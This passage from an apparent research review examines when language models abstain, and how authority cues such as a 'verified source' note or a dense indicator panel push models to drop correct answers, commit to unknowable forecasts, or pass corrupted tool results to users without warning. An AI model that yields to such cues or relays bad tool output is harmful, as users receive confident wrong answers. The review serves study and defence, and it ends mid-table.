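Differences in prompt wording explain part of the contrast between the studies. In the free-abstention phase, the prompt listed abstaining as an option and included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". RiskEval's basic prompt mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule.

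Moon tested the effects of wording and stakes separately on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated a threshold and gave credit for abstaining equal to that threshold, so at a threshold of 0.75, a model would earn 0.75 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer. At that threshold, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points.

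Prompt wording can greatly affect how often GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, abstains. In RiskEval, it rarely adjusted to the penalty. In *I-CALM*, which used questions about lesser-known facts, it answered 97% of questions with no special instruction but only 29% when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. It answered 56% when the prompt asked for its confidence, gave principles for responsible answering, and offered 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

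The third prompt led GPT-5 mini to decline 64% of the questions it got wrong and 19% of those it got right, counting the guesses the researchers later made it give on the questions it had declined. At the same coverage, a threshold on its stated confidence did slightly better, with an error rate of 32.3% among the answers released, compared with 35.5% when the model decided for itself. The same model can therefore choose reasonably well which questions to decline under one prompt and ignore large penalties under another.

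*I-CALM* found that the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect on selective answering. RiskEval offered no such reward, which may be one reason its models kept answering. In Moon's experiments, however, the threshold was the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that having any reward for abstaining may matter more than its size.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

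A model might ignore the stakes because it can't estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare the estimate with the threshold. Moon tested the second possibility by including in the prompt the probability that the model's answer was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. A gradual response can score well below 1 even if its thresholds are in the right places (Moon gives an example that scores 0.22), but the models scored lower still. Poor confidence estimates therefore can't fully explain the behavior of these small models, which barely responded to the threshold even when given the estimate.

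A fixed cut-off doesn't fully describe the models' decisions either. When the prompt left out the line about how to reply, a higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. For one version, as many as 40% of questions had a pattern of decisions that no fixed estimate of correctness could justify, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. The number in the prompt affected the decisions, but the models didn't use it as a threshold.

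The choice of confidence measure plausibly explains some disagreements. Kumaran compared measures on the same answers and found that stated confidence and token probabilities predict different things. This explanation is less convincing for RiskEval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal estimate could fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. But a model that compared any fixed estimate with the correct threshold would answer fewer questions as the threshold rose from 9% to 99%, unless almost none of its estimates fell between those values. Nobody has checked this for RiskEval's models by measuring token probabilities on the same questions.

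Timing may also matter. Kumaran's models first gave an answer and then decided whether to commit to it, while RiskEval asked for everything at once. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices when they had only the decision to make, or when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected reward. This suggests that some models can carry out the steps separately but don't reliably combine them.

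The evidence on difficulty is indirect. RiskEval found that models responded little to the penalty on both hard and easy tests, so difficult questions can't be the only cause. This failure to respond does more harm when questions are difficult. On GSM8K, by contrast, most models answered almost everything correctly and had little reason to abstain.

Differences between models are harder to separate from differences in prompts and questions. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. Moon tested four fully trained small models with a similar prompt and questions from the same benchmark, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. Larger models may respond better to the stakes, though still not enough, but the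 two groups differ in training as well as size.

RiskEval's models all date from 2025, and newer models differ greatly in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two of the eight models.

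A model that can't identify the correct answer can't detect when it is missing, so a small increase in abstention doesn't prove that a gate is poor. But the models' default abstention rates differed far more than these increases did. This comparison didn't vary the penalty for errors, so it doesn't show whether the newest models adjust to that penalty any better than those in RiskEval.

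## How authoritative-looking inputs change answers and actions

How trustworthy an input looks can affect whether a model answers and what it answers. An authority cue is wording or presentation that makes a claim look trustworthy without adding evidence, such as the word "verified" or a screen full of financial indicators. Such a cue can raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. It may also lead the model to act with little change in its stated confidence.

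### Questions that nobody can answer

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 language models to predict outcomes that are close to a coin flip. The main set had 40 cases, and a typical question was whether a price would be higher in ten trading days. Prices rose in half the cases and fell in the other half, and all of these changes happened after the models' training data ended. Nobody could have supplied a fact that settled these questions.

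The prompt gave the model the role of an analyst's assistant with a client waiting. The model could give a probability, search the web for information up to that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counts every choice to answer as "commitment", whatever probability the model gives.

| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
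| A full panel of prices and technical indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Commitment also rose with the amount of data in three other domains. It went from 9.4% to 34.7% for cryptocurrency prices, from 4.2% to 36.8% for sports, and from 9.1% to 55.7% for rain ten days ahead. The weather result is the weakest evidence of the three because the panel included a real forecast with some predictive value.

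As a control, Aggarwal paired the same panels with questions that could be answered from the data, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models never declined these questions and made one error in 859 answers. They could therefore read the panels, although reading a number off a screen is much easier than judging whether a forecast is possible.

Choosing to answer isn't necessarily a mistake here, because 50% is the best possible forecast for a coin flip and the prompt set no penalty for answering. With the full panel, only 7.5% of decisions were answers with a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. Most of the 54% were therefore cautious forecasts, and calling them "commitments" overstates the harm.

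### True panels and false ones

Real indicators might contain a little information about future prices, which could explain the effect. To test this, Aggarwal replaced the indicator values with the same asset's values from a different date, and kept the panel consistent so that no model could detect the change. Each of the 12 models saw 24 events in four versions.

| Panel | Commitment |
|---|---|
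| Short, real data | 24.5% |
| Full, real data | 37.6% |
| Full, six indicators from an earlier date | 38.3% |
| Full, every number from a different date | 36.8% |

Aggarwal's summary describes the 24.5% baseline as having no panel, but it included a price, a seven-day change and two indicators, according to the methods section. The rise to 36.8% is therefore the effect of a fuller display, and the effect of having any display at all could be larger.

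Whether the panel's numbers were true made little difference. The commitment rate was 0.8 points lower with the completely false panel than with the real one (90% interval −4.5 to +2.7). Aggarwal calls the two rates equivalent because the interval lies within five points of zero, but chose that margin after seeing the first estimate.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than Aggarwal's conclusion that the "authority" of the packaging, rather than information, leads models to act. The models couldn't tell that the numbers were false, so a model that studied every indicator and wrongly believed that trends predict prices would respond equally to both panels. Commitment was only 3.5% when an equally professional-looking panel showed obviously irrelevant data for a different asset, so the models did take some of the content into account.

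### Which models responded

The averages combine models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Short panel | Full real panel | Full panel, false indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4% to 17% | 4% to 17% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B | 88% to 100% | 88% to 100% | 88% to 100% |
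| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus, Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three Claude models account for about three quarters of the increase from the short panel to the full real one. When every number was false, they committed on 40.3% of cases, the same as with real data. The zero for Qwen3.7-plus means little, because three quarters of its replies were unreadable and Aggarwal counted those as not committing.

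How easily a panel swayed a model also depended on the questions, so these results don't support a fixed ranking of models by susceptibility. In the experiment on cryptocurrency, sports and weather, Claude Haiku 4.5 never committed with the heaviest panel, while Claude Opus 4.8 committed in 86.1% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 committed in 19.4%, although it never committed in the table above.

### Did the panels change what the models believed?

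Commitment rose by 48 points from the bare question to the full panel, while the average distance between the stated probability and 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Aggarwal takes this as evidence that the panel affected the gate and left belief almost unchanged.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer. The first average comes from about 31 answers and the second from 257, and we don't know what probabilities the models would have given for the cases they declined. A small change in confidence can also cause a large change in how often a model answers. If a model answers whenever its confidence is above 56%, and most of its estimates rise from 55% to 58%, it goes from answering almost nothing to almost everything.

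Another of Aggarwal's experiments suggests that belief did change. Aggarwal gave seven models 16 cryptocurrency events with different numbers of indicators and had them estimate their "edge", or predictive advantage.

| Indicators shown | Commitment | Average reported edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 9.2 |
| 7 | 50.0% | 14.1 |

The reported edge rose along with commitment, so the panels probably affected both what the models believed and how willing they were to act.

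In another test, the models had to classify each question as knowable or unknowable before acting. With the full panel, they called 90% of the questions unknowable, and commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. A similarly long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. Across the bare and full-panel conditions, the models answered 4 of the 910 questions they had called unknowable (0.4%). The full-panel percentages also imply that they answered nearly every question they hadn't called unknowable.

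Once a model had stated the judgement, it acted in line with it. This doesn't show that the models made the judgement when nobody asked for it. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that offering "unknowable" as an option suppressed the effect, so asking a model to classify may create the judgement as well as reveal it.

As in earlier experiments, a threshold applied outside the model did better than the model's own decisions. On a mixed set of questions given to six open-weight models, the best threshold on reported edge separated answerable from unknowable questions with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices. Excluding web searches, which counted as errors, raises the models' accuracy to 73.9%. Aggarwal chose the threshold using the same questions, which somewhat inflates its accuracy.

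Aggarwal also reports that the stated probabilities pointed the wrong way, with an AUROC of 0.346 for predicting price rises across the 257 answers given with the full panel. If the outcomes really are unpredictable, though, no forecaster can be reliably wrong about them, because reversing the forecasts would then predict the outcomes. The reported interval, 0.280 to 0.413, is about as wide as 257 independent answers would produce. But the answers cover only 40 events, and the models agreed with one another about 90% of the time. With 40 independent observations, the interval would run from roughly 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

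### Training a 3B model to decline

Aggarwal then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 540 invented cases about subjects such as dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable cases came with a detailed panel that didn't settle the question. Each of these was paired with a case whose panel did settle it, so the model couldn't succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

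The trained model never committed on the original 40 cases at any level of evidence, though with so few cases a true commitment rate of up to 8.8% is still plausible. Not every refusal was sensible. When two prices were displayed, the model asked for a web search 27 times, although no search could reveal a future price. The trained 3B model was compared with the 12 larger models, not with itself before training, so it is unclear how much training improved it.

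The training carried over to other subjects. Aggarwal scores each run by the share of unknowable questions declined minus the share of answerable questions declined, so 100 points is perfect and a model that declines everything gets zero. Over six runs, scores ranged from 62 to 100 for cryptocurrency, 83 to 100 for sports and 75 to 100 for weather. Deleting the 24 sports questions from the training data left the sports range unchanged but lowered the worst cryptocurrency score to 46.

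In these tests, every unanswerable question was about the future and every answerable one was about the present, so the model could have learned to decline anything containing the word "will". Aggarwal checked this with 240 new items. Some asked about the future but had an answer, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. Others asked about the present but had no available answer, such as the result of a die already rolled and covered. The model declined none of the 48 answerable questions about the future and all 54 unanswerable ones about the present. This is strong evidence against the shortcut, although words like "fair" and "covered" may have helped the model identify the unanswerable questions.

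The gate was less reliable when the prompt asked for a decision and a probability with no space for reasoning. The main run's scores fell to 54 for cryptocurrency, 4 for sports and −8 for weather. Across eleven trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 88.9–98.6% to 46.3–77.8%. The versions trained on all 540 cases mostly ran useless web searches instead of declining. One version trained without the sports questions did much worse, committing on all 48 unknowable cryptocurrency and weather questions with probabilities an average of 18.5 points from 50%.

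Aggarwal concludes that the gate holds "exactly when" the format leaves room to reason, but the evidence doesn't support such a strict rule. Another run scored 83, 100 and 88 under the restrictive format. The gate worked perfectly in the original 40 cases, even though the prompt put the line for reasoning after the decision, so what the model wrote there can't have influenced the decision. A better test would give the model the same questions with and without space to reason before deciding.

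Training the gate also changed the confidence scores. The training examples used only two probabilities, 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no". Under the restrictive format, the models trained on all 540 cases were right on 57.2% of the answerable questions they answered, but their average confidence score was 84.0%. These scores would be a poor basis for an outside threshold.

### A note from a "verified source"

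In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) studied questions that, unlike unknowable ones, have a right answer for a model to abandon. They asked eight models trivia questions and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. They then counted how often each model switched to X on questions it had answered correctly without the note.

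| Model | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion caused the fewest flips and a "verified" source caused the most. The notes named the same wrong answer, so their wording mattered, not just their presence.

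Most models were less likely to follow a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the wrong answer than to follow the source note. The note raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by 0.8. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure".

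Kumar and Chopra also looked for separate causes inside the models. They measured the average change in a model's activations when a source endorsed a wrong answer, and the average change when a user did. They then removed one of these average changes while the model answered. The table gives the change in how often the model followed the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Pattern removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
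|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In all three models, removing a pattern had more effect on the matching kind of cue than on the other kind. The separation is only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user pattern did. The two patterns are very similar, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99, so the difference in their effects must come from the small part they don't share.

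OLMo-2 and Gemma-4 were exceptions. In OLMo-2, removing a pattern for the model's general assistant persona reduced agreement with sources as much as removing the source pattern did, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Gemma-4 often followed the notes, but no intervention on its activations had a reliable effect.

Kumar and Chopra studied answers and did not test whether a misleading source changes what an agent does next. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) comes closer by corrupting the results that agents received from web searches, other models and code. The agents often adopted the wrong results, sometimes after questioning them in their reasoning, and passed them on to the user without a warning.

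### Recognizing authority is not the same as using it

A model can register how authoritative a claim sounds without letting this affect its answer much. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false statements about familiar facts. Qwen2.5-7B, however, followed these statements about 90% of the time when they were worded confidently (the grass is "definitely purple") and about 14% of the time when they were described as an "unverified rumor".

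To find out what caused the difference, they measured how strongly each prompt activated a pattern associated with authority, then swapped these values between matching high- and low-authority prompts. The swap scored 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, but these figures add the effects of both directions, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. On a 100% scale, they are 34%, 28% and 15%. Authority therefore has a measurable causal effect through this pattern, but most of the difference in behaviour remains unexplained.

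In a test on US states and countries, Shih and colleagues added redundant instructions that left the facts unchanged. The effect of authority fell from 45 to 12 percentage points in one case and from 49 to 7 in the other. A classifier could still read the level of authority from the activations almost perfectly, which suggests that the models still encoded this information but hardly used it.

Similarly, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that a source's track record shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only about 0.7 percentage points, even in cases where the model had correctly identified the more reliable source. Asking a model which source is more reliable is therefore a poor test of which one it will follow.

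### When the cue raises confidence in a wrong answer

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to exam questions saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular option was correct. One of the 11 models tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 54.3% of medical questions right with no endorsement. Its accuracy fell to 18.7% when a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong option and rose to 92.4% when the physician endorsed the right one.

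The wrong endorsement also made the model more confident. Its entropy, which is lower when probability is concentrated on fewer options, fell by 0.261. Wrong endorsements from medical students and a chief resident had slightly raised entropy, so the increase in this model's confidence seems to depend on the endorser's rank.

Results for other models were mixed. On a second set of medical questions, a physician's wrong endorsement raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's entropy by 0.174, and a third-year student's wrong suggestion cut Phi-4's entropy by 0.652 without lowering its accuracy. Some of the extra confidence may therefore come from seeing any suggestion, whoever makes it.

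Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, traced the same kind of effect in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A physician's wrong hint left accuracy on the test questions at 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The authors say the models had answered these questions correctly without a hint, but they also report a baseline accuracy of about 60%, so the exact size of the drop is unclear. Probability moved abruptly from the right option to the hinted one late in the network.

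Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the right answer. Their main evidence is that, on questions where the model had changed its answer, classifiers trained on activations without hints could no longer find the right option. But late in the network, such classifiers may only detect whichever option the model is about to give. In one of their examples, Gemma evidently still had the relevant knowledge, because it reasoned correctly about a diabetic patient's urine values before contradicting that reasoning and choosing the option the physician had endorsed.

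Tools can inflate confidence as well. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that evidence tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident.

### Two routes past the gate

An authority cue can change a model's belief, making it confident in a wrong answer, or it can change how the model acts while leaving its belief much the same. This difference determines whether a confidence threshold helps, for example in a system that releases an answer only if the model chooses to give one and its confidence is at least 80%.

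| | Without the cue | With the cue | Result of the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief changes | Gives option A, which is right, with 75% confidence | Gives option B, which is wrong, with 85% confidence | Releases the wrong answer |
| Action changes | Thinks a price will rise with 55% confidence and declines | Thinks it will rise with 58% confidence and answers | Blocks the answer |

When only the model's action changes, a threshold applied outside the model can work well. In Aggarwal's main experiment, the models committed on 54.0% of cases with the full panel, but a threshold of 65% on their stated confidence would have let through only 7.5%. Asking the model to judge whether the question is knowable also helped, as did fine-tuning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked agents' beliefs and choices in simple grid worlds and likewise concluded that some failures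 come from how an agent turns information into action.

When the cue changes what the model believes, the wrong answer passes the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold to 90% would block the wrong answer in the example, but it would also block every correct answer with a confidence between 80% and 90%. A more direct check is to ask the question again without the cue and send the case to a person if the answer changes.

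Suppose each question has two possible answers. The model alone is right 80% of the time, the source is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the model always follows the source.

| Out of 100 questions | Number | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | Released, right |
| Only the source right | 18 | Sent to a person |
| Only the model right | 8 | Sent to a person |
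| Both wrong | 2 | Released, wrong |

For 100 answers, the check lowers coverage from 100% to 74% and selective risk from 10% to 2.7%. A person has to review the other 26 answers, including 18 where the source had corrected the model. The check also relies on the source and the model making errors independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on more wrong answers, and the check will miss them.

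The routes can also overlap. Aggarwal's panels may have used both, since the reported edge rose with the number of indicators. To separate the routes, a study would have to ask the model for a probability on every case, including those it declines. The flip rates for "verified source" notes can't separate them either, because they are based on the model's answers and not its confidence. The effect of inserting doubtful and confident sentences into a model's reasoning is ambiguous for the same reason.

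### When following a source is a mistake

Doctors and reference books are usually right, so it makes sense for models, like people, to rely on them. In the example above, always following the source raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. But on a test with only wrong notes, the same model would change all its correct answers to wrong ones, a flip rate of 100%. A high flip rate therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on sources too much.

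Bayes' rule shows when it should switch. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model gives its own answer a probability $p$, and an independent source that is right with probability $r$ endorses the other one. The probability that the source's answer is right is

$$\frac{r(1-p)}{r(1-p)+(1-r)p}$$

This probability is above one half exactly when $r>p$. With $r=0.9$ and $p=0.8$, it is 69%, so the model should switch even though it will sometimes give up a correct answer. With $p=0.95$, it is 32%, so the model should keep its own answer. The same comparison between model and expert determines when to defer.

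*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this to models that follow sources imperfectly. Let $G$ be a model's accuracy alone, $P^+$ its accuracy after seeing a right suggestion and $P^-$ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. If right suggestions help more than wrong ones, consulting the source improves accuracy when

$$r>\frac{G-P^-}{P^+-P^-}$$

If a model is right 70% of the time alone, 95% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% of the time after a wrong one, suggestions improve its accuracy when their source is right more than 67% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time alone and responds to suggestions in the same way, the source has to be right more than 93% of the time. The same source can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, so no rule based only on the source is best for both.

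These formulas require the source's actual reliability, which may differ from what a model is told. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) told models how often a source was correct, then had the source endorse a wrong option. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma's rate of following the wrong option rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%. The study rightly does not call Gemma's response excessive, since a source that is right 90% of the time deserves weight. Whether the response was too strong depends on how sure Gemma was of its own answer and whether it had reason to believe the stated reliability.

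Following a source is an error when the model gives it more weight than its reliability on that kind of question justifies. The word "verified" is weak evidence of reliability by itself, because anyone can write it. A claim's position is no evidence of reliability, but *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that all five models were more likely to agree with an authority's wrong claim when it came after the question instead of before it. Several authorities also had more effect than one, which can be reasonable if they reached their views independently.

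The price forecasts are a simpler case. If the outcome is a coin flip, a panel can't raise the chance of being right above 50%, even if every number on it is true. The panel can be a reliable source for yesterday's price, but that doesn't justify answering the question about next month's.

A good remedy should make a model resist wrong sources without ignoring correct ones. Kumar and Chopra removed an activation pattern for authority from Qwen3.5, which reduced how often it gave the wrong answer endorsed by a source from 42.7% to 5.2%. They did not test whether the model still learned from correct sources. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, agents prompted to verify tool results adopted fewer wrong ones and largely kept their accuracy when the results were correct.

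## Training a model to abstain or placing the gate outside it

A developer can build the gate into a language model's weights by training the model to decline some questions, as fine-tuning taught a 3B model to decline coin flips. Alternatively, the model can answer every question while a separate rule withholds answers with low scores, as in RiskEval. A separate rule is easier to adjust, so training is worth the loss of control only if it produces better answers or better decisions.

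### How a reward becomes a threshold

TruthRL (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, a model that maximizes these rewards answers only when its probability of being right is above 50%. Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer to 9 would raise the threshold to 90%.

The model doesn't need to be given this rule. During training it attempts each question several times, and the algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose five attempts at a question produce one right answer, three wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.4, so abstaining did better than average and becomes more likely. If instead three attempts are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is +0.4 and abstaining becomes less likely.

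The penalty affects the model only through these rewards, so a hospital that later wants a threshold of 90% instead of 50% has to retrain the model. The exception is a model trained with different penalties stated in its prompts and rewards that match them. It could learn to answer a question when the penalty is 1 and decline the same question when the penalty is 9.

In practice, even retraining may not move the threshold. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of three sets of factual questions. They kept TruthRL's rewards for right and wrong answers but changed the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability $p$ of a correct answer is above $(1+r)/2$. The coverage and error rates below are averages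 over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 55.4% | 27.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 55.4% | 28.1% |

The implied threshold tripled, but average coverage hardly changed. With a reward of +0.5, a well-calibrated model would release only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right, so at most 25% of them should be wrong. The error rate exceeded 25% in six of the nine combinations.

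In another test, one model's coverage stayed close to 100% when the reward for abstaining was −1. Raising the reward to −0.9 made coverage fall abruptly, although the implied threshold was only 5%. Further increases had little effect.

The training algorithm, GRPO, probably explains this. It normally divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread of rewards for that question. Suppose four attempts are wrong and the fifth is an abstention. After the division, abstaining has the same advantage over the wrong answers whether it earns −0.9 or 0. The size of the reward for abstaining therefore matters only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Once all five attempts are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Che and colleagues that likewise attributes the collapse to vanishing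 training signals.

### What abstention training improves

A model trained to abstain can have a lower error rate because it withholds answers that would have been wrong or because it has learned to answer better. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects by comparing the model before and after this training at the same coverage.

Suppose the starting model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. An outside gate withholds 40 answers, 34 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors among 60 answers, or 26.7%. A trained model also declines 40 questions, including 34 that the starting model got wrong, but it has learned to answer three of the other 16 correctly, which leaves 13 errors among 60 answers, or 21.7%. Its lower error rate comes from those three corrections and doesn't show that it is better than the outside gate at choosing what to withhold.

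This is close to what Zhang and colleagues found. On average, the starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. An outside gate reached 84.6% when it used semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among several sampled answers, but only 59.5% when it used the average log-probability of the answer tokens. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from correcting errors, which lowered its error rate by about 5 percentage points. One weakness of this comparison is that abstentions are scored against the starting model's answers, so an abstention counts as good even if training had taught the model the right answer.

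The result suggests training for accuracy alone and adding the gate afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS:

1. Train the model with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so that abstaining never pays.
2. Have the trained model answer every question, and give each answer a score from a separate estimator.
3. Release the answer if its score reaches a threshold.

Moving the threshold makes the system stricter or more lenient without retraining. The researchers tried four scores: token probabilities, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, semantic entropy based on ten extra samples, and a probe, which is a logistic regression that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

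They then compared TAPS with three trained gates. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to add that it is sure or unsure, based on whether the starting model knew the answer. UCPO is a newer reinforcement-learning method meant to prevent the collapse described above. In each row, all the systems answer the same share of questions, and both outside gates use a probe.

| Trained gate | Average coverage | Risk with the trained gate | Risk for the starting model with an outside gate | Risk for TAPS |
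|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than leaving the starting model unchanged and adding a probe. After UCPO training, Qwen3-8B answered 41% of the PopQA questions, and 72% of those answers were wrong. TruthRL improved on the starting model, but training for accuracy improved on it slightly more and kept the threshold adjustable.

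The advantage over TruthRL is less secure. Across all three abstention rewards, TAPS with a probe had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, averaging 1.5 percentage points lower overall. That average advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on which TAPS's error rate was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's was 0.3 points lower. Abstention training had no clear advantage in these experiments, which is enough to favour the adjustable method, but the results don't show that outside gates always make fewer errors.

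Accuracy training also often made Llama's token probabilities, self-judgements and semantic entropy worse at ranking its answers. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. Anyone who updates a model and keeps the old gate could miss such a change.

### Training the score and leaving the threshold outside

Training can also improve the confidence score used by a threshold outside the model. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to state higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The training method, RLSR, does not reward abstaining.

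For each update, the model answers each question in a batch several times and states its confidence each time. RLSR ranks all these answers by confidence. A right answer earns a reward that depends on its rank, and a wrong answer at the same rank receives an equal penalty. With five answers, the amounts from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. Each amount is the weight that an error at that rank has in the area under the risk-coverage curve. The penalty for a wrong answer is more than eleven times as large at the top of the ranking as at the bottom, so the model earns more reward if it gives high confidence only to answers that are likely to be right.

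After training on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B made far fewer errors at the same coverage. The last column gives results on six other datasets, including mathematics and science.

| Training | Risk at 10% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 62.2% | 45.1% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 54.5% | 58.2% | 46.9% |
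| Reward for accuracy and calibration | 46.5% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| RLSR | 34.0% | 42.8% | 40.5% |

The calibration reward produced the best-calibrated model on HotPotQA, with an average gap of 5 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 24 for RLSR. But its confidence was nearly the same on right answers (45% on average) as on wrong ones (39%), while RLSR's averaged 89% and 52%. These confidence averages cover only questions that all the trained models got right or all got wrong, so differences in accuracy can't explain the result.

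At half coverage, the improvement over no training shrank from 19.4 percentage points to 4.6 on unfamiliar datasets. Luo and colleagues also set a target of 75% accuracy on medical exam questions, which the models answered correctly less than 60% of the time. On the test questions, RLSR released only 3.0% of its answers, and 78.9% of those were correct. That is about 30 correct answers out of 38, so the true accuracy could easily be below 75%.

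### Announcing the rewards in a prompt

Stating the rewards in a prompt requires no training, so anyone can change them at any time. The *I-CALM* prompt combined payoffs, a request for a confidence score and principles for responsible answering. It lowered the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong from 53.3% to 35.5%, while coverage fell from 97% to 56%.

Each part of the prompt affected the result. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the principles, the figures were 68% and 42%. Without the request for a confidence score, coverage fell to 25% and the error rate to 26%, but the model declined questions less selectively.

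GPT-5 mini's own choices about when to abstain were slightly worse than a threshold on its stated confidence, but Llama 3 8B's were better. At the same coverage, Llama's error rate was 51.5% with the prompt and 57.1% with the threshold, while the two methods were nearly equal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The announced payoffs change GPT-5 mini's behaviour but don't set a threshold. *I-CALM* tried extreme payoffs, apparently without the principles. The coverage figures below are estimates from the error and abstention rates the paper reports.

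| Right, wrong, abstain | Threshold with the best expected score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
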